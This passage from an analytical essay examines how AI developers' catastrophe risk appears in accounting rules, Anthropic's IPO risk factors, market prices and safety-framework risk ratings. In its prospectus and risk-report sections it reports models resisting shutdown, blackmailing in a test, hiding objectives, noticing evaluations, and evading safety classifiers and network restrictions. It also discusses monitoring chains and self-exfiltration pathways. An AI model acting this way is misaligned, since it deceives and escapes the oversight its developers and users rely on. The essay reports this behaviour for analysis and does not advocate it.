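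The commitments also make a catastrophe more dangerous for Anthropic. If a severe accident or a government order stopped it from selling its models, it would lose revenue at once but still owe many of the payments. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic can end a deal with SpaceX from 2027 on 90 days' notice, while a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. Reuters, as cited by IBTimes UK, reported from an earlier draft of the prospectus that the commitments came to $518 billion or more over a decade, and that for about 80% of them Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. IAS 37 would require a provision once the unavoidable cost of such a contract exceeded its expected benefits. The US rules have no general requirement of this kind, so a US developer could report some of these losses year by year as the payments came due.

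### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 were leaked. Cape Fear Advisors write in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the journalist Ed Zitron reported the accounts and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI spent about $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, which left it with an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was much larger, at $60.4 billion.

Both numbers are cited as OpenAI's loss for the year, and they differ by $39.5 billion because the net loss includes items outside the running of the business. The operating loss is more useful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic lost about $1.75. Close to half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft. None of these figures measures what OpenAI might owe from lawsuits or accidents, which belongs in the notes on contingencies in a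 company's accounts.

### The case for the rule

A company can report a $94 billion loss because its shares did well, yet record nothing for a disaster it openly warns about. The main defence of recording nothing is that managers would abuse the freedom to set reserves. If the risky firm could deduct its own estimate of the expected loss, a 1% risk would reduce its reported profit in an ordinary year from $8 billion to $5 billion. But its managers could just as easily defend 0.5% or 2%, and so report anything from $6.5 billion down to $2 billion. No auditor could prove them wrong, because a short record without disasters is consistent with all of these estimates. Managers could choose a high estimate in a good year and a low one in a bad year, and investors would see steady profits however the business was doing.

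Companies have used even ordinary reserves to smooth their reported profits. In 1998 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, criticised firms for keeping "cookie jar reserves", which they built up in good times and drew on when profits fell short. In 2002 the commission found that Microsoft had kept between about $200 million and $900 million of reserves without proper support during the mid-1990s. Microsoft settled without admitting or denying the findings.

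A reserve also protects victims less than its name suggests, because it is an accounting entry, not cash set aside. A company can record one and still spend the money on computers. Even if the risky firm deposited $3 billion in the bank every year, after ten years it would have only a tenth of what the disaster costs.

Zero is also an estimate, which weakens the defence, and it is always too low for a company with a real tail risk. Investors learn nothing from it, even though managers cannot manipulate it. Companies could avoid much of this problem by publishing an estimate without deducting it from profit, which the rules already allow. AIG published its modelled hurricane losses in 2006, although it had no reserve for storms that had not yet formed.

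The other way to get around the rule is to buy insurance. The insurer sets the premium, so managers cannot adjust it to suit their results. If the risky firm could buy $300 billion of cover at a fair price, it would have to deduct a premium of at least $3 billion a year, even though it may not set up its own reserve for the same disaster.

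## What Anthropic's prospectus and other stock-market filings disclose

A company cannot deduct a future catastrophe from its profit, but US securities law can require it to warn investors about one. Companies publish these warnings, called risk factors, in their annual reports and in the prospectus for a first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Reporters read a later draft in September, and Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October.

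### The duty to warn

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, an SEC rulebook for filings, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky". The company must explain how each risk affects it and add a summary of at most two pages if the discussion is longer than 15 pages. The SEC discourages warnings that would apply to any business and requires any that are included to appear at the end of the discussion.

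A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh both the event's probability and its likely size relative to the company. This test is much closer to calculating an expected loss than the accounting test is. The risky firm's 1% chance of losing $300 billion is too small to record in the accounts, but it could easily be material because the loss would equal 37 years' profit.

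Item 105 does not require numbers, however. Item 305 of the same rulebook does, but only for market risks such as changes in interest rates and currencies, and it permits value at risk as one method. A company may therefore have to estimate what it would lose if interest rates rose, but it can describe a catastrophe in words alone.

The duty under Item 105 also concerns harm to the investment, so deaths or damage among third parties matter only if they lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation for the company. Anthropic, for example, warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

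### Liability for a misleading prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, if it misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. Investors do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

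Suppose an investor bought Anthropic shares in the offering at $83 and sued when they were worth $50. The investor could claim up to $33 a share, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion. All the claims together could not exceed that amount, because nobody can recover more than the offering price.

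The newsletter The State of AI argues that this liability gives Anthropic's warnings a weight they lacked in essays and interviews, where talking about extinction carried little risk for the company and helped set it apart from rivals. That is partly right, but investors sue over risks a company left out, and hardly ever over risks it included unnecessarily. Courts are also more likely to dismiss a suit over an optimistic forecast if specific warnings accompanied it. Lawyers therefore have good reason to add a warning even when the danger is slight, so a long list of warnings may reflect only their caution.

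Section 11 is a stronger check on outdated warnings. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has ruled in two cases involving companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside software developers for about three years. Staff warned executives in a memo that making the fault public would attract regulators, and the company did not disclose it. In its next two quarterly reports Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit revived a shareholder lawsuit in 2021, reasoning that warning that something could happen may mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million.

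Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that people might gain improper access to its users' data, when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders pursue their claim over this warning, even though Facebook may not yet have known that the episode would hurt its business. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

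The Sixth Circuit has read risk factors differently. In a 2015 case about Yum Brands, the owner of KFC, it reasoned that investors understand them as warnings about the future and would not infer that nothing has gone wrong so far. Both Ninth Circuit rulings came early in their cases, before anyone had proved the facts at trial.

### What Anthropic warns about

Boston 25 News counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page October filing. Reuters journalists Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that risk factors took up about 80 of the September draft's 261 pages, compared with 48 for the description of the business.

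Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly from AI systems that people misuse, weaponise or allow to act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic acknowledges that this concern exists within its own organisation. The company also warns that its models could "resist shutdown", hide or manipulate information, and behave in ways "resembling blackmail".

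Anthropic's warnings about its own safety tests may matter more for estimating the risk. In the September draft, it described models' awareness of being tested as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well in the test and badly afterwards, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Anthropic also warned in the draft that some capabilities emerge unexpectedly in training and may go unnoticed until they cause a serious incident. Nolan reports that, in the published filing, Anthropic says models have become better at concealing their objectives and its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".

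Anthropic increasingly relies on these models to write its code and do its research, including safety research. A flaw in one model could therefore weaken the checks on the next. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that flaws passed from model to model would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

Anthropic writes that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. The National Law Review quotes a further warning that the company may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all, and could face "potentially significant uninsured losses". BP also kept most of its accident risk, but it did so by choice.

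Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* notes that some of the possibilities in the September draft had already occurred in some form. In May 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* reported that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail people when it faced being shut down. It did so in a fictional scenario that Anthropic set up to test it, and Anthropic published the result itself. Shareholders would probably struggle to base a claim like those against Alphabet and Facebook on this behaviour, because it was public knowledge and had harmed nobody.

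Real incidents create more legal risk, and Anthropic did mention some. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing describes a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous models can do unintentionally. These incidents show that the risks are more than hypothetical, but readers can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many others there were and how much the models were used.

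### What the warnings leave out

News coverage of Anthropic's prospectus gives no probability for a catastrophe and no range for what one might cost the company. AIG, by contrast, published a modelled loss for hurricanes. Anthropic names its most alarming risk prominently, which AIG did not do with its swaps, but an investor who has read all 93 pages could still put the yearly chance of a severe accident anywhere from one in a million to one in ten.

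People at Anthropic have given numbers elsewhere. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from current models is low and that his concern is superintelligence. These are personal judgements about AI as a whole, not estimates of Anthropic's own liability, and the company's lawyers would have had trouble defending them as facts in a prospectus. Still, the words "could" and "may" are rather uninformative for probabilities this high.

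The commentator thezvi criticises the filing for mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Most press coverage treated it as extraordinarily alarming. The warnings fill 93 pages, but much of that space covers chips, customers, regulation and other ordinary business problems. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies new listings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in these filings.

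Wang and Soni found no figure for safety spending in the September draft of the prospectus, although Anthropic described its safety work as "resource-intensive" and said that the returns were uncertain and that the work competes with computing power and staff for limited funds. Earlier that month, the company had separately disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

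That 6% is a share of research computing, so it excludes salaries and the computing that serves customers. Converting it into dollars requires knowing how much Anthropic spends on research computing. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025 on computing to train and run its models. If all of that had been for research and the July share had applied all year, the safety portion would have been about $440 million. Research computing presumably cost less than $7.33 billion, because some of that money went on serving customers.

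One week may also not be typical. A company that is testing a new model before release could use a much larger share of its computing on safety than it did a month earlier. Even a reliable figure for safety spending would not show how much that effort reduced the risk.

### SpaceX, the large technology companies and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Wang and Soni count about 38 pages of risk factors in the 277-page main body of its prospectus, or 14%, compared with 28% for Anthropic's October filing. Those 38 pages also cover the risks of rockets and satellites. But page count is a poor measure of danger, since Anthropic's models did not become 16% riskier when its risk section grew from 80 pages to 93.

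Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are already listed, so they update their risk factors in annual reports. Microsoft warned in 2018 that AI algorithms might be flawed and their training data biased, and Alphabet added a warning about AI a few months later. In the annual reports they filed in 2025, all three companies said AI could produce inaccurate or harmful output, lead to legal claims and regulation, and require heavy spending that might not pay off, but none warned investors about human extinction.

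The difference does not show that their models are safer, because materiality depends on the size of the company as well as the size of the harm. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, so a $10 billion AI accident would have cost it about five weeks of profit. The same accident would have cost Anthropic more than twice its 2025 revenue. A diversified company can therefore disclose less about an AI accident than a specialised one, even if the accident would do the public the same damage.

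OpenAI has published no risk factors for shareholders. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later signalled it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks. By 19 November, according to AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50*, the company was not planning to list until the following year. US rules let a company keep its draft private until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. If OpenAI never reaches that point, the public may never see the draft. Its leaked accounts don't include risk factors either, because these are not part of audited accounts.

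### Whether investors learn from risk factors

Researchers have studied risk factors mainly in annual reports, where the SEC has required them since 2005. The text is at least partly specific to each company. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more, and that they gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors also appeared to use the information when they priced the shares.

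Much risk-factor disclosure seems to tell investors little. Bao and Datta (2014), in *Simultaneously Discovering and Quantifying Risk Types from Textual Risk Disclosures*, used a computer model to sort risk factors by subject and checked whether share prices became more or less volatile after companies published them. About two-thirds of the subjects had no detectable effect. Some of the others were followed by lower volatility, perhaps because investors had feared something worse.

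Specific warnings seem more useful than general ones. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how often companies used names, places, dates and amounts in their risk factors. When risk factors were more specific, the market reacted more strongly and analysts could better assess the companies' risk. By this standard, Anthropic's account of the September 2025 hacking campaign should be more useful to investors than its sentence about existential risk.

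Investors may also be slow to notice what a company has changed. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each company's reports with its own earlier ones. Companies that rewrote their reports tended to do worse over the following months, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Buying shares in companies that kept their text and betting against those that changed it earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models predicted. Prices hardly moved when the reports came out, which suggests that few people had compared the two versions. Investors can make this comparison for Anthropic only once it publishes later filings, in which a dropped sentence or a new incident may reveal more than the 93 pages did.

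These studies can detect the effect of risks that materialise often enough to show up in share prices across thousands of companies, but they cannot establish whether anyone correctly prices a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The reason is the same as why ten years without such a disaster do not rule out the risk.

### What the share price reveals

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set on 10 November. They opened 34% higher, at $111.50, on 19 November. The Tech Portal values the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued.

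The opening jump in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence that investors read the warnings about extinction and were not worried. Since 1980, newly listed US shares have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day of trading, according to Ritter's figures, so part of such a jump is normal. Anthropic also sold only about 7% of its shares in the offering. Most existing holders cannot sell freely for up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Many of the people who know most about the company's models therefore had little influence on the first price.

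Even if investors were well informed about the risk, its effect on Anthropic's share price would be too small to pick out. Suppose Anthropic had the same expected loss as the risky firm, $3 billion a year for ever, and had to bear all of it. Discounted at 10% a year, that loss is worth $30 billion today. This is less than 3% of a $1.1 trillion valuation, or about $2.26 a share. By comparison, the price moved by $28.50 before the first trade, and early analysts' figures ranged from a fair value of $92 at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research.

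A risk that could destroy the company would have a larger effect, but an outsider who sees only the share price could not tell it from slower growth. If a firm's profits will grow by 6% a year indefinitely and its investors want a 10% return, its shares are worth 25 times next year's profit. A 1% chance each year that the firm collapses and its shares become worthless would lower that multiple to about 19.6, a fall of 22%. The shares of a firm with no risk of collapse would have the same value if its profits grew by 4.9% a year instead of 6%.

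### What the bonds reveal

Bonds should be more revealing, because a bondholder gains nothing if Anthropic grows faster than expected but loses money if the company cannot pay. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt, which is repaid after other debts in a bankruptcy, yields about 8.5% a year.

As a rough rule, the extra yield on a risky bond equals the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors would lose. If, to take illustrative figures, safe bonds paid 4.5% and holders of the junior debt expected to lose 60% in a default, the extra 4 percentage points would imply a default risk of about 6.7% a year. The true chance is probably well below that, because investors also want to be paid for bearing uncertainty and for holding debt that may be hard to sell. Companies rated BB+ have historically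 defaulted at a rate well below 1% a year.

Whatever the right number is, it covers every reason Anthropic might fail to pay. Its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed, and NDTV Profit notes that slower growth could raise the risk of default. A lender could demand 8.5% for that reason alone. Anthropic could also still repay the bonds after a severe accident. AP puts the company's debt at $6.2 billion, and The Tech Portal puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion, so it could lose $100 billion and still have several times what it owes its lenders. Repayment would be at risk only if other obligations, such as the computing contracts, used up the rest.

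### Why no price reflects extinction

The most extreme event in the prospectus is AI killing everyone. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case, so investors cannot get a warning of it from either.

Suppose a share will be worth $100 next year if humanity survives, and ignore interest. Let e be the probability that it does not survive. An investor decides how much cash, x, to give up for the share. If everyone dies, the share is worthless, but so is the cash. The investor therefore compares the two only in the case where people survive:

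(1 − e) × $100 = (1 − e) × x

The survival probability cancels, so x is $100 whether e is 0.1% or 25%. An investor who takes Amodei's estimate seriously therefore has no financial reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares than one who thinks it absurd. Selling the shares, betting against the company, or suing under Section 11 would not help, because nobody would be left to collect or to pay.

Interest rates might still carry some information about the risk of extinction. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expected the world to end soon would save less and borrow more, which would push up long-term interest rates after inflation. Rates were low at the time, and the paper concluded that investors did not expect either an AI catastrophe or an AI-driven boom in the next few decades. This argument assumes that investors have thought about the question and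 are willing to act on their views. Rates also rise for other reasons, including government borrowing and an AI boom, so a high rate would not show that investors feared extinction, and it would not measure the risk from any one developer.

A disaster that bankrupted Anthropic but left courts and stock exchanges working is different, because cash would keep its value while the shares lost theirs. Investors who expected such a disaster would pay less for the shares today. However, limited liability caps their loss, so even an accurate share price could reflect only the chance of the disaster, not all the damage it would do.

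## How developers estimate the chance of severe failure

A share price can reflect only what investors know, and a developer knows more about its models than investors do. Frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish part of what they find. Most do this under a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024.

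### From a named danger to a judgment

The three frameworks work in roughly the same way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules, and the *System Card* (2026) published with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 applies them. The steps for chemical and biological weapons of known types are as follows.

1. Anthropic names the danger, which is that someone uses a model to make and release such a weapon.
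2. It sets a capability threshold. A model crosses this one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
3. It tests the model with automated questions. For its most capable models it may also ask outside experts to probe for dangerous help, and run trials that compare people working with and without the model.
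4. It adds safeguards if the model crosses the threshold or if it can't be sure. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and security against theft of the model.
5. It judges the risk that remains. For Opus 5 it called this risk "low but still not negligible".

Only the fifth step concerns how likely a disaster is. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

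| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the framework aims to prevent | "Catastrophic", such as existential threats | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe", without a figure |
| Highest threshold for automating AI research | AI progress at twice its normal rate, or a model that could replace all Anthropic's researchers at up to five times the cost | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or a superhuman research agent | A model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost |
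| Standard for the remaining risk | An argument that the benefits justify it | Safeguards that reduce it sufficiently | An acceptable level |

The numbers measure damage or the speed of research. Anthropic's "twice the normal rate" means two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together make training nine times more effective in a normal year, Anthropic would look for an 81-fold (9 × 9) gain in one year. None of the three companies gives a figure for the remaining risk it would accept.

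The companies also define disaster differently. A $300 billion accident, like the one in the earlier example, would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so the same accident might fall outside its ratings. Its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, is narrower still and covers irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. If an agent destroyed a bank's records, that would not meet the description, however much the bank lost.

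### "Very low" in July, "low" in September

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and rated its misalignment risk "very low". Anthropic started from its earlier risk assessment of an older model, Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying behaviour, and its ability to act covertly gave Anthropic no reason to trust its assessment less. Opus 5 also did better than earlier models in an automated behavioural audit.

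Anthropic's strongest direct evidence came from monitoring its staff's use of Opus 5. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an aim of its own. Anthropic found no malicious acts and no attempts to evade oversight. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 10,000 attempts in 100 million responses. The system card's summary does not convert this rate of minor misbehaviour into a probability of catastrophe.

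Anthropic has described Fable 5's risk inconsistently, which makes the comparison with that model less reliable. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it had rated the risk "very low", but in the June card for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, it wrote that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low".

Anthropic has used these words since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models then in use. The company used them again in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Opus 5*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a fuller version of the July rating, which the table includes.

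| Date | Models | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Low |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
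| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The August rating comes from a 186-page risk report, Anthropic's second on its models as a group. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had already changed its rating for other leading models between the cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the difference between the two cards may reflect what it had learned about all of these models rather than a greater danger from the newer one.

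According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, and changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. It had set the earlier rating assuming that this safeguard was fully working.

Anthropic does not say what probability it means by "very low" or "low". The United Nations' climate panel defines "very unlikely" as a chance of at most 10%. A reader used to that scale would find Anthropic's ratings alarming, while one used to aircraft safety might take "very low" to mean one in a billion. Investors had the same problem interpreting AIG's "remote".

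These words commit Anthropic to little, and the change from "very low" to "low" did not in itself oblige it to do anything. Under its policy, the company must publish a risk report every three to six months, analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also either keep to the safeguards it describes or report noteworthy changes. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and a separate trust must approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally tied each capability level to required safeguards and promised to pause without them, but dropped that promise in February 2026.

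### What OpenAI's "Critical" measures

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. In its April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. On 1 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. It began releasing the model two days later but restricted the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group.

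OpenAI's term "Critical" describes what Astra can do, while Anthropic's "very low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards, so a Critical model doesn't necessarily pose a higher remaining risk. Suppose a strong model would cause a severe attack in 10% of years without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 99% of those attacks. The remaining risk is 0.1% a year. If a weaker model has a 1% risk without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent half the attacks, the remaining risk is 0.5% a year, five times as much. OpenAI could therefore release a Critical model and still believe that the danger was small, but that belief depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented 90% of attacks instead of 99%, the strong model's remaining risk would be ten times higher, at 1% a year.

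### A risk model with numbers

Some researchers try to calculate the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led review, describes a method that Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025. The analyst chooses a representative scenario, splits it into steps and estimates how each step would go without AI. The analyst then uses model test results as a guide to how much AI changes each estimate, and combines the steps into an overall risk. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

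The following example has a similar structure but uses invented figures. Criminals want to use a model to attack a large company's critical systems.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 20 |
| Share that get past the developer's safeguards | 30% |
| Share of those that break into the company's network | 20% |
| Share of those that take control of critical systems | 10% |
| Share of those that do at least $10 billion of damage | 5% |

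The expected number of successful attacks a year is

20 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.006

or one about every 167 years. If the average successful attack costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $300 million a year.

If all five estimates are too low by a factor of two, the true figure is 32 times higher, or an attack about every five years. If all five are too high by a factor of two, it is 32 times lower, or an attack about every 5,300 years. These extremes differ by a factor of about 1,000, even though each estimate is off by only a factor of two.

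If the five errors are independent, some will partly cancel others out, and the typical combined error is a factor of about 4.7, which gives an attack every 35 to 790 years. But independence is a generous assumption, because a model that is better at hacking than its tests suggested will probably be better at several steps at once, so the errors will be in the same direction.

Multiplying the percentages also works only if each one covers just the attacks that got through the earlier steps. Suppose 10% of companies have weak networks and 10% have weak control systems. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, 1% of companies have both. But if the same badly run companies have both, the figure is 10%, and multiplying would understate the risk tenfold.

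In its August risk report, Anthropic broke misalignment risk down in much the same way, but used words instead of numbers. For each kind of misalignment, it considered the chance that the problem exists, the chance that it leads to serious harm and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. For misbehaviour it had already seen, these were roughly high, low and low. The words have no set numerical values, so the overall risk they imply can vary widely. If "high" means 0.9, the product is about 1% when each "low" means 0.1, and about one in a million when each "low" means 0.001.

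Anthropic's case for its safeguards also depends on a chain of claims: a model that intended harm would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where the company was monitoring, the monitors would notice at least one, and staff could then step in. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of being detected, ten attempts would all go unnoticed only 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the monitors cannot recognise this kind of behaviour at all, that probability rises to about 5%. The eleven-month gap in the classifiers shows that a safeguard can have a lasting fault that nobody notices.

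A chain covers only the scenario that somebody wrote down. Anthropic listed eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, including flaws hidden in code and a model that copies itself to outside computers, and argued separately that unlisted ways add little risk. The argument about unlisted ways is harder to check because it rests mainly on Anthropic's staff having looked carefully and been unable to think of others.

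### How much risk would be acceptable

An estimate helps with a decision only if there is a limit to compare it with. Other industries have such limits. US nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's safety regulator considers an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance of happening is more than one in 5,000 a year.

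The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the chance of human extinction from AI to one in 100 million a year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024 that developers decide how much risk is too much and use that limit to choose their capability thresholds. They advised against basing release decisions mainly on risk estimates, which they thought too unreliable.

The invented cyberattack shows why they were cautious. Suppose a regulator applied the British limit to attacks that do $10 billion of damage. The central estimate of 0.006 a year is 30 times the limit, and the model would comply only if all five estimates were double their true values, so it is fairly clear that the model exceeds the limit. If the central estimate were 0.0004, the same range of errors would mean the true figure could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the limit to 64 times the limit, and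 the regulator would learn very little.

Developers also cannot show from experience that a severe failure is extremely unlikely. By the clean-record formula, they would need about 300 million years without a disaster to show that a risk is below one in 100 million a year. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by separately measuring the failure rates of pumps, valves and other reactor parts. AI developers have few comparable measurements, and they replace the model before they can collect many.

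### Executives' own estimates

In September 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI turns out "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, calls the risk "non-zero" but has declined to give a number because he thinks it would imply more precision than anyone has.

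Amodei's 25% and Anthropic's "very low" rating cover different things, so they need not conflict. Amodei was talking about bad outcomes in general, including deliberate misuse, from every developer's models over many years. Anthropic's rating covers one danger from one model or a small group of models.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 25% applies to the next 20 years and that five developers each release four models a year. That makes 400 models. If they all carry the same risk and the risks are independent, each has a chance of

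1 − 0.75^(1/400) ≈ 0.07%

of causing the disaster, or about one in 1,400. The same arithmetic applies to reactors: if all 94 or so in the United States ran exactly at the regulators' limit of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one damaged core over 30 years would also be about 25%.

The two views are therefore compatible, but one in 1,400 is about seven times the limit for a reactor, and the harm is far greater. If "very low" means a chance of about that size, other dangerous industries would not consider it low. Amodei may expect most of the danger to come from future models, in which case today's models could be much safer than the average. Anthropic's ratings would then have to rise well above "low" before the dangerous models arrived, which would require its tests to detect the change.

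### Objections and replies

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published in 2025 by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or how it would estimate the probability of that risk. The three writers believe that superintelligent AI built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster.

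Collman and his co-authors think the companies make two basic mistakes. First, the companies treat the dangers they can foresee as the whole risk. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough, yet it also promised to make a compelling case that no danger it had left out was substantial. Second, they treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it shows only the minimum, because a user may later succeed with better tools or more attempts. Collman and his co-authors want developers to publish their best estimates, even rough ones, and update them, as NASA does for the risk of losing a spacecraft.

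The critique predates Anthropic's risk reports, which address part of it. Anthropic now has to assess the risk left after safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings are still in words rather than numbers.

Ziosi and colleagues reach a similar but milder conclusion, calling risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries. Developers rely mainly on capability tests, which measure what a model can do but cannot on their own express a risk, and there is little guidance on how to estimate risk from the results. Small changes in a test's wording can also change its result considerably. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's more immediate problem is that its best tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

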